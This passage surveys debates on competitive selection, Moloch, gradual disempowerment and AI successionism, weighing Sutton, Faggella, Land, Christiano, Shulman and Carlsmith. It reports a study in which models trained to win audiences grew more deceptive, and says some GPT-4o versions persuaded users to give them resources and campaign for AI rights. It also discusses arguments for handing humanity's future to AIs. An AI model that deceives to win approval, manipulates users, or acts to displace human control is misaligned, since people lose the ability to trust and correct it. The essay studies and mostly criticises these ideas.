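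Friendly surroundings wouldn't prevent the loss of care. If a crowd punishes anyone who breaks its rules, selection will favour pleasing the crowd, but as a means of having more descendants. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it. This is a serious problem for Millidge's hope that competition will produce affection. Millidge and Hanson both expect a great deal of cooperation, but Hanson expects the cooperators to know that they are doing it to have more descendants.

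Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a useful bridge for the public but leaves fewer descendants as a result. Civilisation gains a bridge, but the tendencies that led her to build it become rarer, so later generations build fewer. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off. The answer depends partly on how people come to build bridges. If thousands of strangers admire her bridge and copy her, her generosity can spread without her having any children. Hanson replies that a habit spreads for long only if it helps to reproduce the whole package of traits that carries it, and that someone who makes the colour purple popular to her own detriment is promoting a fashion that will eventually fade.

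This seems too strict for ideas that move easily between people. Celibate monks have recruited other people's children for well over a thousand years. But they depend on a wider society that keeps having children, and they might find few recruits in a population where every mind tracked its own reproduction.

In a note added to the post, Hanson concedes that there may be many stable outcomes, and that maximising reproduction could also serve other values in some of them. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

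### Moloch

Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the essay Millidge was answering, brought these ideas to a wide audience. Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes the essay's central principle, that sooner or later someone gets the chance to "throw some other value under the bus" for an advantage. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest have to copy them or disappear.

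In one of his examples, rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food is scarce. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and their descendants take over the island. In another example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer uses one, each earns $700, but a farmer who switches his off earns $999 while the others earn $699.

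The lake can die even if all the fish farmers still value clean water, because each saves $300 by switching off their filter and loses only $1. Among the rats, the population itself changes because the artists die out. Alexander often treats these two processes together, though they need different remedies. An enforceable rule would save the lake at once, but the rats would need a permanent limit on their numbers.

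The blog Nintil replied that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would change a lot. In the lake, that wouldn't be enough. A farmer who weighted each neighbour's income at a twentieth of his own would count the harm to them as about $50, much less than the $299 he gains. He would leave his filter on only if that weight were at least about three-tenths. Slight concern could still help by making farmers willing to vote for an inspector and pay his wages.

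Alexander recognised that the world still has plenty of art and some clean lakes. He suggested that spare resources, physical limits, coordination and the need to please customers and voters have all held competition back, and he feared that technology would weaken these restraints. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the newsletter writer Zvi counts 14 traps in Alexander's essay but considers them much less complete in practice. Governments hand out favours to companies, for example, but few of them seize most of a country's wealth. This is good evidence that competition among humans leaves a lot of room for other values, but weaker evidence about minds that could copy themselves and never needed to sleep.

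### The same pressure in today's economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary economic progress could remove one of these brakes. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. An employer needs staff, a government needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs obedient soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business, and a country that protects human jobs will fall behind its neighbours. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies might become like one that relies on oil, with less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

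This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone intending it. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people can't rely on votes to make up for what they have lost in wages. Unlike Bostrom's scenarios, in which the values of lineages of minds change over many generations, this one could leave people as kind as ever while their wishes had less and less effect on what happened.

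The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that a single person has almost no power against the rest of society, yet the rest of society rarely unites to rob her. He sees no good argument that AIs would collude against humans, and he expects checks and balances to continue, with many people owning AI systems.

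The argument doesn't require collusion, however. Nobody conspired against working horses, but their numbers collapsed once tractors were cheaper. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because horses owned nothing, whereas people with shares in AI companies could live well without working. But those shares would keep their value only if the state protected them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would keep protecting people they no longer needed.

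Others object that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and act in time. They might, but understanding a trap isn't always enough to escape it, as with the farmers on Alexander's lake, who all know exactly why the fish are dying.

Batu El and James Zou (2025) have tested a small part of the mechanism. According to the abstract of their study, which Language Log quotes in *"Moloch's bargain?"*, they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. Among the voters, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Deception increased even when the models had instructions to be truthful. The audiences were simulated, and the models were adjusting to feedback, not reproducing, but the experiment still shows that rewarding models for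 success with an audience can make them less honest even when nobody asks them to deceive.

### Stopping the process

If this view is right, capability decides who survives, and values result from competition rather than determining who wins it. Kindness affects a lineage's survival only by speeding or slowing its growth, and selection will remove kindness wherever it slows growth. Minds that care about the future can't secure it just by setting a good example, so they have to change what competition rewards while they still have the power to.

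Bostrom thinks only a singleton could reliably stop competition from removing care. Suppose a government taxed away a tenth of the surplus of any lineage that spent nothing on welfare. Every lineage would then grow at 9 per cent, and caring would no longer be a disadvantage. But if only one country introduced the tax, its economy would grow more slowly than its neighbours', and they would eventually dominate it. The rule would have to cover everyone and last indefinitely, because a lineage that found a way to grow even slightly faster would restart the process. A singleton could enforce bad values just as firmly, so it makes a good outcome possible without making it likely.

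Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behaviour in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a "crucial era". Once colonists are racing away in every direction at close to the speed of light, no government can catch them.

Hanson also sees no way out other than stopping evolution, but he rejects that option. In *On Evolved Values* he argues that it would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, that the civilisation would risk slowly decaying as the universe changed around it, and that the arrangement would last only until it met expanding aliens. He would rather accept strange descendants, though he has since also worried that human cultures are drifting because they face too little selection. Alexander, by contrast, hopes that people will build a superintelligence that shares human values and can act as a gardener, keeping competition from destroying what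 they love. The philosopher Nick Land welcomes the process that Alexander wants to stop.

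## The view that intelligence should continue whoever carries it

Successionists would accept or welcome the replacement of humans by artificial minds, but they disagree about what would make it good. Some expect the successors to have better values than ours, and some think they should choose their own. Others, including Land, value the growth of intelligence regardless of the goals it serves.

It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay that describes successionism as a niche position with influential believers. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) says it is not a fringe view and cites a September 2025 symposium in New York that drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. But attendance was by invitation, so although the symposium shows that the idea has reached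 the leading AI companies, it doesn't show how many of their staff accept it.

### Mind children

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its best-known image, that of machines as humanity's children. He thought that people pass on much of what matters to them through culture, and that machines could inherit this culture and take it further than human bodies can. Such machines alarmed him less than they alarmed others because he considered them our offspring, "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". The AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes this explanation in his critical essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025).

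Parents generally accept that their children will outlive and may surpass them. But a child is born with human emotions whatever its parents do, while a machine has only the values its training happens to produce.

The most prominent advocate today is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports his advice to understand intelligence well enough to create or become "beings of greater intelligence". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

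1. No government or organisation can make humanity follow a single plan.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion applies to AI-enhanced people as well as to machines. The first step would fail if the main powers agreed on a limit and enforced it. The last step is doubtful for small differences in intelligence, since the most intelligent people seldom run governments, but more plausible for a difference as large as that between humans and chimpanzees. The argument is a prediction and does not show that the outcome will be good. Sutton told Patel that some possible outcomes are bad.

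Richard Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Humans and other organisms are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. A couple can have a child, for example, without knowing how a brain learns. Designers who understood intelligence could improve it deliberately, and the minds they made could design others. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports his claim that creating such machines is part of humanity's role in the universe.

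Today's AI systems don't fit this history well. Engineers can copy a language model perfectly but can't fully explain how it works, so in Sutton's terms it resembles a replicator more than a designed being. Even if designed minds do come after living ones, a later stage isn't necessarily better.

Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replies that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would not want to hand them power.

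### Successors with better values

Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. He compares consciousness to a flame that humanity now carries, and that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He asks whether we should let AIs carry the flame if they could take it much further, and experience bliss and kinds of value that we can't imagine.

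Under this proposal, an unfeeling machine would not be a worthy successor, however powerful it became. *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), an interview with Faggella recorded that January, discusses successions to avoid. The cosmologist Martin Rees sets a similar condition. The full title of Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

Without an agreed test for consciousness, people might step aside for a machine that talks convincingly about feelings it doesn't have. Kulveit points out that some versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking skill at persuasion for moral progress. If humans had died out by the time the mistake became clear, nobody could correct it.

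An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, proposes handing control to AIs that pursue what is good. It gives four replies to the worry that the result would be alien to us. First, the future is likely to be far from ideal without a handover, so the handover only has to be better than the alternative. Second, human values will change greatly over long periods even without AI. Third, we could make a deal in which present values govern the space around us and the AIs create as much value as possible further away. Fourth, many philosophers think that what is objectively good is what we would want after ideal reflection.

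If billions of galaxies are within reach, the proposed deal would let us keep our own while the AIs gave up less than a billionth of the total. But once the AIs were much stronger than us, the deal would last only as long as they chose to honour it. It therefore depends on the AIs having good values, which the deal is supposed to make less important.

The first reply compares a handover with never handing over, but people could also wait. Suppose a handover to AIs with good values would achieve 90 per cent of the best possible future, a handover to AIs that only seemed good would achieve nothing, and keeping control would achieve 10 per cent. If the AIs have a 50 per cent chance of being good, handing over achieves 45 per cent on average, far more than keeping control. But if a century of research raised that chance to 90 per cent, waiting would achieve 81 per cent, minus whatever was lost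 through delay. Kulveit also argues for waiting, because humans could become far wiser, individually and together, before they decide. Waiting works only if nobody else hands over first, which is why Sutton's claim that humanity can't follow a single plan matters.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) gives little support to some successionists' hope that greater minds will be kinder without anyone having to arrange it. Van Belle lists principles that a conscious superintelligence might follow and rates his confidence in each. He has low confidence that a more conscious being would be more moral, or that AIs would feel they owed anything to the species that made them. He has high confidence that the moral views of such beings would vary more than ours, so the worst of them might be more malicious than we can imagine.

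Van Belle also has high confidence in a principle he calls "recurprocity", which is that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its own, greater successors would treat it well in turn. He admits he has no empirical evidence for any of the principles. Recurprocity would not persuade a superintelligence that expected no successors, or that could build them to be loyal however it treated humans.

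On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, Carlsmith suggested that a worthy successor might instead be a whole civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, with AIs as tools that help people think more clearly about what is good. People could then correct their mistakes along the way, rather than having to judge a finished mind once and for all.

### Successors who choose their own values

At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton questioned whether AIs should share our goals. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considered it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so people and AIs could do the same. He didn't want self-driving cars to be free to choose their goals, but he thought that we should regard some AIs as citizens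 and that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong.

A thought experiment by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer helps show the appeal of this position. He imagines humans whose values are aligned with those of ants. These humans never develop science, and presumably miss much else that we value. If humans would have been worse off serving ants loyally, a superintelligence might be worse off serving humans loyally. Conitzer takes no side on whether AIs should be free.

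However, people live together despite their differences partly because they have roughly equal power, and a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation. At the same conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there are almost no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have driven many animals to extinction, usually for food or land and seldom out of hatred.

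It is also unclear how a mind could choose its values from nothing. If engineers decline to give an AI good goals, it will still get goals from its training data and rewards. It will then judge any new goal by the ones it already has, as Omohundro's chess robot does. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would therefore probably keep that goal even if it were free to choose another.

Patel compared the task to raising children. He said parents shouldn't decide that their son will be president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on, though he accepted that we might teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary. That goes beyond neutrality, because a successor that respects people's refusal gives weight to what they want.

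### Growth as the aim

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that advocates developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes online as Beff Jezos. Vox quotes his statement that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Verdon bases his case on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter can organise itself when energy flows through it. In Verdon's reading, the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He sees life and intelligence as results of this process and wants people to help it along.

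Even if this physics is sound, it doesn't show that people should promote whatever tends to happen in the universe, which includes the decay of corpses. Energy use is also a poor measure of what most people admire about intelligence, since a burning library turns free energy into entropy much faster than its readers do. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a commenter who defends a milder successionism says people should distrust any mathematics that assigns the highest value to a uniform cloud of gas. Maximising entropy would produce something like that cloud.

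Land's argument is about minds and doesn't depend on physics. In rejecting the orthogonality thesis, he claims that the drive to think better undoes any fixed goal. Everything animals want for its own sake, he says, began as a means to something else. Enjoying food, for example, began as a means to survival. He concludes that the drives Omohundro described are the only final goals. He also argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it to make paperclips. To improve without limit, a mind must be willing to let its thinking change anything about itself, including what it wants.

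Instrumental goals do often become final ones, but people now love music and chess for their own sake, and few treat them only as ways to become more powerful. A mind can also keep a goal without ceasing to think, as the paperclip maker does when it studies physics in order to make paperclips. Land's ideal mind also has a final goal, to become more intelligent, so it is one of the many minds that the orthogonality thesis allows. His claim that this mind would win is a separate prediction, and winning would not make its future good.

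### Neutrality about substrate and neutrality about values

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", meaning that Musk favoured humans over digital minds merely because they were human. The charge is a reasonable objection to someone who thinks a mind made of silicon can't matter. If two minds have the same experiences, hopes and relationships, it is hard to see why one should matter less because of what it is made of.

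Let W(s, v) be the worth of a future whose carriers have substrate s and values v. Neutrality about substrate means that

W(neurons, v) = W(chips, v)

for any values v, provided that everything else that matters, including experience, is the same. It doesn't follow that W(chips, kindness) equals W(chips, cruelty). People already make this distinction among themselves. A kind ruler and a cruel one both have brains made of neurons, and nobody calls it prejudice to prefer the kind one. Someone can therefore accept AIs as full moral equals and still refuse to hand the future to one that wants only paperclips.

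Some critics also reject neutrality about who carries intelligence. *Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways chimpanzees might be replaced. In one, they gradually evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay favours a future for our actual descendants, even if they spread more slowly and there is less objective value in total. It allows, however, that a worthy successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost certain. Vox argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

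A successionist could reply that loyalty to a race or a nation has seemed just as natural. But loyalty to one's own family or species doesn't have to involve contempt for anyone else. A father may save his own child before a stranger's without thinking the stranger's child is worth less.

### What an expansion-only world would contain

Suppose values stop mattering and the fastest-growing minds take over. Carlsmith has considered what would fill a world run by minds that value only growth and the consumption of resources, for their own sake. He calls these minds "locusts".

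They would have impressive technology, because they would need spacecraft, and they would probably keep learning to beat intelligent rivals. A listener suggested to Carlsmith that a superintelligence might release a mindless, self-copying blight in each galaxy. He agreed this was possible but thought intelligence would become necessary once there were enough competitors and new problems.

He treats consciousness as an open question. It may come with any mind that can examine its own states and model both itself and the world, and a mind that plans voyages between galaxies would probably do all of this. If consciousness is more fragile than that, competition could eliminate it and produce the rich civilisation Bostrom describes, in which nobody is conscious. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) offers some support for the first possibility. It starts from living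 bodies, which have to sort what they sense into good and bad for them, and argues that a mind can't reach human-level abilities without feeling. But because the theory starts with organisms shaped by natural selection, it may not apply to software that engineers can copy and repair.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about joy. Expanding minds would often get what they want, which might bring pleasure, but he doubts that this is enough, since a thermostat would then enjoy reaching 20 degrees. Efficient things can be beautiful, as a gazelle is, but he finds missiles and factories less attractive. Cooperation could survive because it is useful, but its usefulness gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. An expansion-only world might at least be varied, because minds would constantly try new strategies, whereas the paperclip maker would repeat one object for ever. Carlsmith compares the expansion-only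 world to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He thinks such a world could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

Consciousness alone would not make the expansion-only world good. If its inhabitants felt triumph when they conquered and terror when they lost, they would all have what Faggella calls the flame, but their world might still be worse than an empty one. Experience makes both happiness and suffering possible, and it need not include felt care.

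*In the infinite game there is no win condition* presents a minority view that moral worth rests on agency, the capacity to act freely, rather than on experience. Sentient and non-sentient minds could then respect one another, and an unfeeling civilisation could have worth. But the paperclip maker has plenty of agency and could use it to end everyone else's. Having agency therefore doesn't guarantee respect for the agency of others, which is a form of concern for them.

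A good future may not require concern for others. Many people would find a galaxy of contented hermits, each absorbed in music or mathematics and unaware of the rest, lonely but still good. But it would last only while no hermit wanted another's star. Where minds compete and some are much stronger than others, the weak are safe only if the strong care about them or something else restrains the strong.

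### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and argues that it attracts people because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who builds advanced AI may know the arguments that it could end humanity, yet want to be a good person. Becoming obsolete is also a sad prospect, and an existential catastrophe is painful to think about. Successionism gives such a person a story in which AI is humanity's child, its victory is inevitable, and its builders are heroes. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining old ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty or the fight against prejudice, until some version of successionism spreads widely. Chatbots may help it spread, because users can become protective of those that claim to be conscious.

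In a related criticism, *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) treats the visions of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as a dream of salvation in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the body.

A comforting belief can still be true, so explaining why people hold a view doesn't settle what should happen. Successionists could also explain their critics' views in this way. Sutton did something like this in Shanghai in September 2025, when he claimed that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

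Kulveit's more direct objection is that successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. He also accuses them of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, then treating it as support for whichever succession is coming. Sutton insists that the change be voluntary, which partly answers the first objection. But he also claims that succession is inevitable, and people can't meaningfully agree to something they can't refuse.

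The commenter on *Alignment and succession* avoids this difficulty by asking for less. He would be delighted if a wonderful new kind of forest existed, even in place of some poorer forests, but he wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. If the same is true of minds, AIs could flourish beside people who chose to remain as they are. Those people would then depend on the AIs continuing to care what happened to them.

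## Whether caring minds can keep up with minds that only expand

Caring minds could try to keep pace with their rivals by expanding first and devoting resources to welfare later, which would leave them with only a tiny handicap. But some kinds of care can't be postponed, and a race across billions of light-years can enormously magnify even a tiny handicap.

### Expanding first and spending later

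In his 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising space at about the same time, with nobody else in reach. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The other, which he called the Locusts, wants only to spread as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the first civilisation would be almost exactly as competitive as the second, because it could send out the same self-copying probes and wait to create happy lives until the probes had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

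Probes sent by caring minds would have to carry only one extra thing, an order to create happy lives at the end. Any self-copying probe has to carry an AI, star charts and a huge technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the order might add one part in a billion to this. Engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the memory, so Shulman suggested that the order might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the probes with the order would be 0.01 light-years behind, less than a four-hundredth of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. Random differences, such as the spacing of stars or a bad meteorite strike, would matter more.

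To estimate how much room for error this leaves, suppose the civilisations start 10 light-years apart, travel at nearly the speed of light, and each keep whatever they reach first. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they would divide a region 10 billion light-years in radius as follows.

| Speed disadvantage of the caring civilisation | Distance behind at the edge | Its share of the region |
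|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | just under 50% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 light-years | 13% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 100 light-years | 0.01% |

The caring civilisation started 10 light-years from its rival, so it does well as long as it falls behind by much less than that. If it falls further behind, the rival's faster probes surround it. Shulman's figure could be 100 times too low without changing the outcome much, but not 10,000 times too low. Neighbours that started a million light-years apart could tolerate far larger differences, up to about one part in 10,000.

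Shulman's argument depends on there being a limit to how much space minds can reach. If they could expand forever, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually leave caring minds far behind those that only expand. In our universe, distant galaxies are moving away, the furthest too fast for any probe to catch, so only those within some billions of light-years are reachable.

The instruction also has to stay intact during the journey. Living things pass on their genes with many errors, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping and the probe keeps three independent copies, the chance that most copies of a given bit are wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 100,000 trillion. This protects the wording of the instruction, but a probe that redesigned its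 own mind might interpret it differently.

Colonists also have to defend the places they reach. If attackers could easily seize a star system, its owners might have to put all their resources into weapons for ever. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help defenders. Even if the need for defence ruled out very long projects, such as drawing on a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, the owners could instead use up their resources quickly to support happy lives.

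The last requirement is patience. In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson agreed that colonists who began with a large part of the front could end up with a large part of the unburned resources, provided they competed as hard as everyone else and waited to use each star for their own purposes until it was too far behind the front to help them compete. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

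### Selection for patience

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that evolution favours patient minds, whether their goals are selfish or altruistic. A mind that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself both have reason to survive, gather resources and stop the other from taking everything. A mind that cares only about the present will spend its resources now and have less influence later, just as the lineage that spent on welfare fell behind the one that reinvested everything.

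Nothing quite like this has happened among animals. Christiano argues this is because animals rarely plan far ahead, so evolution gave them direct desires for the things that helped them multiply. Parents also can't copy their values exactly into their children. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, because the new staff they must hire gradually pull them back towards ordinary opinion. Machines that planned well and copied their goals faithfully would have neither limitation. Christiano expected that selection would then no longer favour some of their goals over others, provided that the goals concerned the distant future.

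Christiano and Hanson agree that evolution will favour minds that leave many descendants, but they disagree about what those minds will want. Hanson expects them to value descendants directly. Christiano thinks a mind with almost any long-term goal would do equally well, because it would produce descendants as a means to that goal.

Christiano also thought that people's long-term values were fairly decent. He guessed that a future shaped by everyone's values might be ten times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. Even if altruists controlled only 1 per cent of resources, he thought they might create most of the value, because others would have little reason to create large numbers of happy people.

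### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later applied similar reasoning to competition between people and AIs with bad goals. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes the assumption that, for any strategy such an AI might use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means power and resources that their owner can later use for any purpose.

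The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works because both players have the same moves and the same aim, three in a row. Agents with different values may have different moves, because one may refuse to do what another is willing to do.

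People may also start with a disadvantage, because they may care less about the distant future than the AIs do. Christiano acknowledged in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that this might give the AIs a one-time advantage, but he didn't think it would change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. If people and AIs began with equal resources, but people devoted only a tenth of theirs to the distant future while the AIs devoted all of theirs, people would control about 9 per cent of the resources set aside for it, though that share might never shrink.

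Wei Dai also doubted that people could always understand a clever strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that deferred to its owner's mistakes would do worse than one that pursued a goal as well as possible. Christiano answered that the owner could tell her AI to gain influence for her to use later, and let the AI choose how. That makes the plan much more practical, but it requires the AI to hand over the influence it gains.

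### Patient fanatics

Fanatics can be patient too. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) divides Christiano's 2013 argument into three premises and disputes all of them. The premises are that those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, and that the future will be good if people with good values have the most influence.

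He tracks how groups spread with the replicator equation, a standard tool in evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. Suppose 1 per cent of people care about the distant future and have good values, and they spread at a rate of 1.5 a year while everyone else spreads at 1. They make up about 10 per cent of the population after five years and 60 per cent after ten. With a rate of 1.1, they need about 17 years to reach 5 per cent. (Crawford's text gives 7, probably a misprint.)

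Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but have terrible plans for it. They start at 0.2 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The well-meaning group grows to about 20 per cent in roughly eight years, by which time the fanatics make up half the population. After 20 years the well-meaning group is back to about 1 per cent. Patience gives both groups an advantage over the impatient majority, but it doesn't help the well-meaning group compete with the fanatics.

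These rates are invented, and Crawford doubts that any fanatical group could keep such a lead. In another example, the well-meaning group spreads at a steady 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. One fanatical group is always spreading faster than the well-meaning one, but each averages only 0.92, so the well-meaning group wins. This fits movements that grow quickly in a crisis and then collapse. But nobody knows whether future fanatics would collapse, especially if they had powerful AI.

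Even a small group can have great influence. Crawford expects well-meaning people to benefit from reasoning better and compromising more readily, but he expects fanatics to be more willing to seize power and silence opponents. He also disputes the premise that patient people will shape the future most. People who care about the future may hesitate to do anything drastic because they know how much they could get wrong, and a politician who thinks only of the next election can still make decisions that have consequences for centuries.

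Crawford argues against the last premise on the grounds that good intentions can fail. Well-meaning people might build an AI that didn't share their values, or give it values they would have rejected after more thought. He concludes that we have no principled way to assign a probability to the future being good. His objections mostly don't affect Shulman's example, because Shulman was comparing probes whose goals were already fixed. They are a stronger challenge to Christiano's hope that the winners would have decent goals.

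### Suffering that cannot wait

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay in Buhler's (2023) series *What values will control the Future?*, argues that the most expansive civilisations will tend to have values that make expansion easier. The series also argues that competition in space will select against concern about suffering in particular. Civilisations can postpone creating happy lives until the competition is over, but they may not be able to postpone preventing suffering.

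Buhler compares two groups that want to create pleasure. The first also wants to avoid suffering, while the second doesn't mind how much it causes. If the first group expanded without precautions, it would expect to cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value it created. He calls x/10 the group's "disvalue penalty". The second group's penalty is zero, so it has no reason to slow down.

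Buhler gives several reasons why the first group can't race now and prevent suffering later. Its probes may contain computer processes that suffer while they work, so it would have to check their design before launch. It would have to prepare for wars with other civilisations before meeting them. It would also fear that an error or a hacker might turn a plan for happy minds into one for miserable minds. Some people who worry about suffering doubt that anyone should colonise space at all. Members of the first group could join the second group's expedition, but arguing for caution would slow it down, and Buhler expects the expedition would drop them unless they kept quiet.

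Leaving late could greatly reduce a group's share of space. In the earlier example of civilisations 10 light-years apart, a group that left five years after its rival would get only a quarter of the region, even if its probes were just as fast. If it left ten years late, it would get almost nothing, because the rival's probes would already be arriving at its home star.

But a group that understood this might decide to race anyway. Suppose it could leave at once and get half of the region, or spend five years removing all risk of suffering and get a quarter. If the whole region is worth 100 units, careful expansion is worth 25. Racing is worth 50 minus a penalty for the suffering it causes. If the penalty is one unit for every 10 gained, racing is worth 45. The group should race as long as the penalty is less than half of what it gains. Competition would then select against acting on concern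 for suffering during the race, though not necessarily against having that concern. A group that gave much more weight to suffering, or refused on principle to cause any, would still fall behind.

Some precautions could also be sent after the probes. Shulman pointed out that probes needn't carry detailed plans and could obey orders sent later. The group could leave at once, spend a century thinking about what makes a life good, then send its conclusions by radio. This wouldn't protect anything that suffered on the way, but Shulman expected probes to consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little computing that might suffer. Accepting orders by radio would also give hackers a way in. Buhler is deeply uncertain how large the effect he describes is and asks for estimates.

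### Rivals who want the waste

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith tried to work out when good values are at a real disadvantage. He began by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. Carlsmith thinks humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at nearly every kind of work. But human values could still compete if capable AIs acted on them, just as parents too frail to fight can still protect their children by hiring a guard.

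This would require AIs that reliably pursue the goals people give them. Building such AIs might take time and money, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith asked what would happen if that tax were zero. Some goals might still be harder to pursue than others because of what they require, just as a general who refuses to bomb cities has fewer options than one who doesn't.

He then separated two problems that he thinks "Meditations on Moloch" treats as one. The first is competition that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Suppose a civilisation that wants happy lives and a paperclip maker each burn 90 per cent of the galaxies they reach to gain speed. If they finish level, each has 5 per cent of the total left. If they had agreed to expand slowly and divide the galaxies equally, each would have 50 per cent. Both would prefer that agreement even though their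 goals are completely different, so they need only a way to make it binding. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will provide one.

The other problem is a rival that only expands, burning galaxies because its goals are to consume resources and spread quickly. Unlike the paperclip maker, it would have no later use for anything it saved, so a proposal to conserve resources offers it nothing. It might accept a truce if fighting slowed it down, but it wouldn't agree to stop burning galaxies. Carlsmith compares restraint towards such a rival to cooperating with an opponent programmed always to defect.

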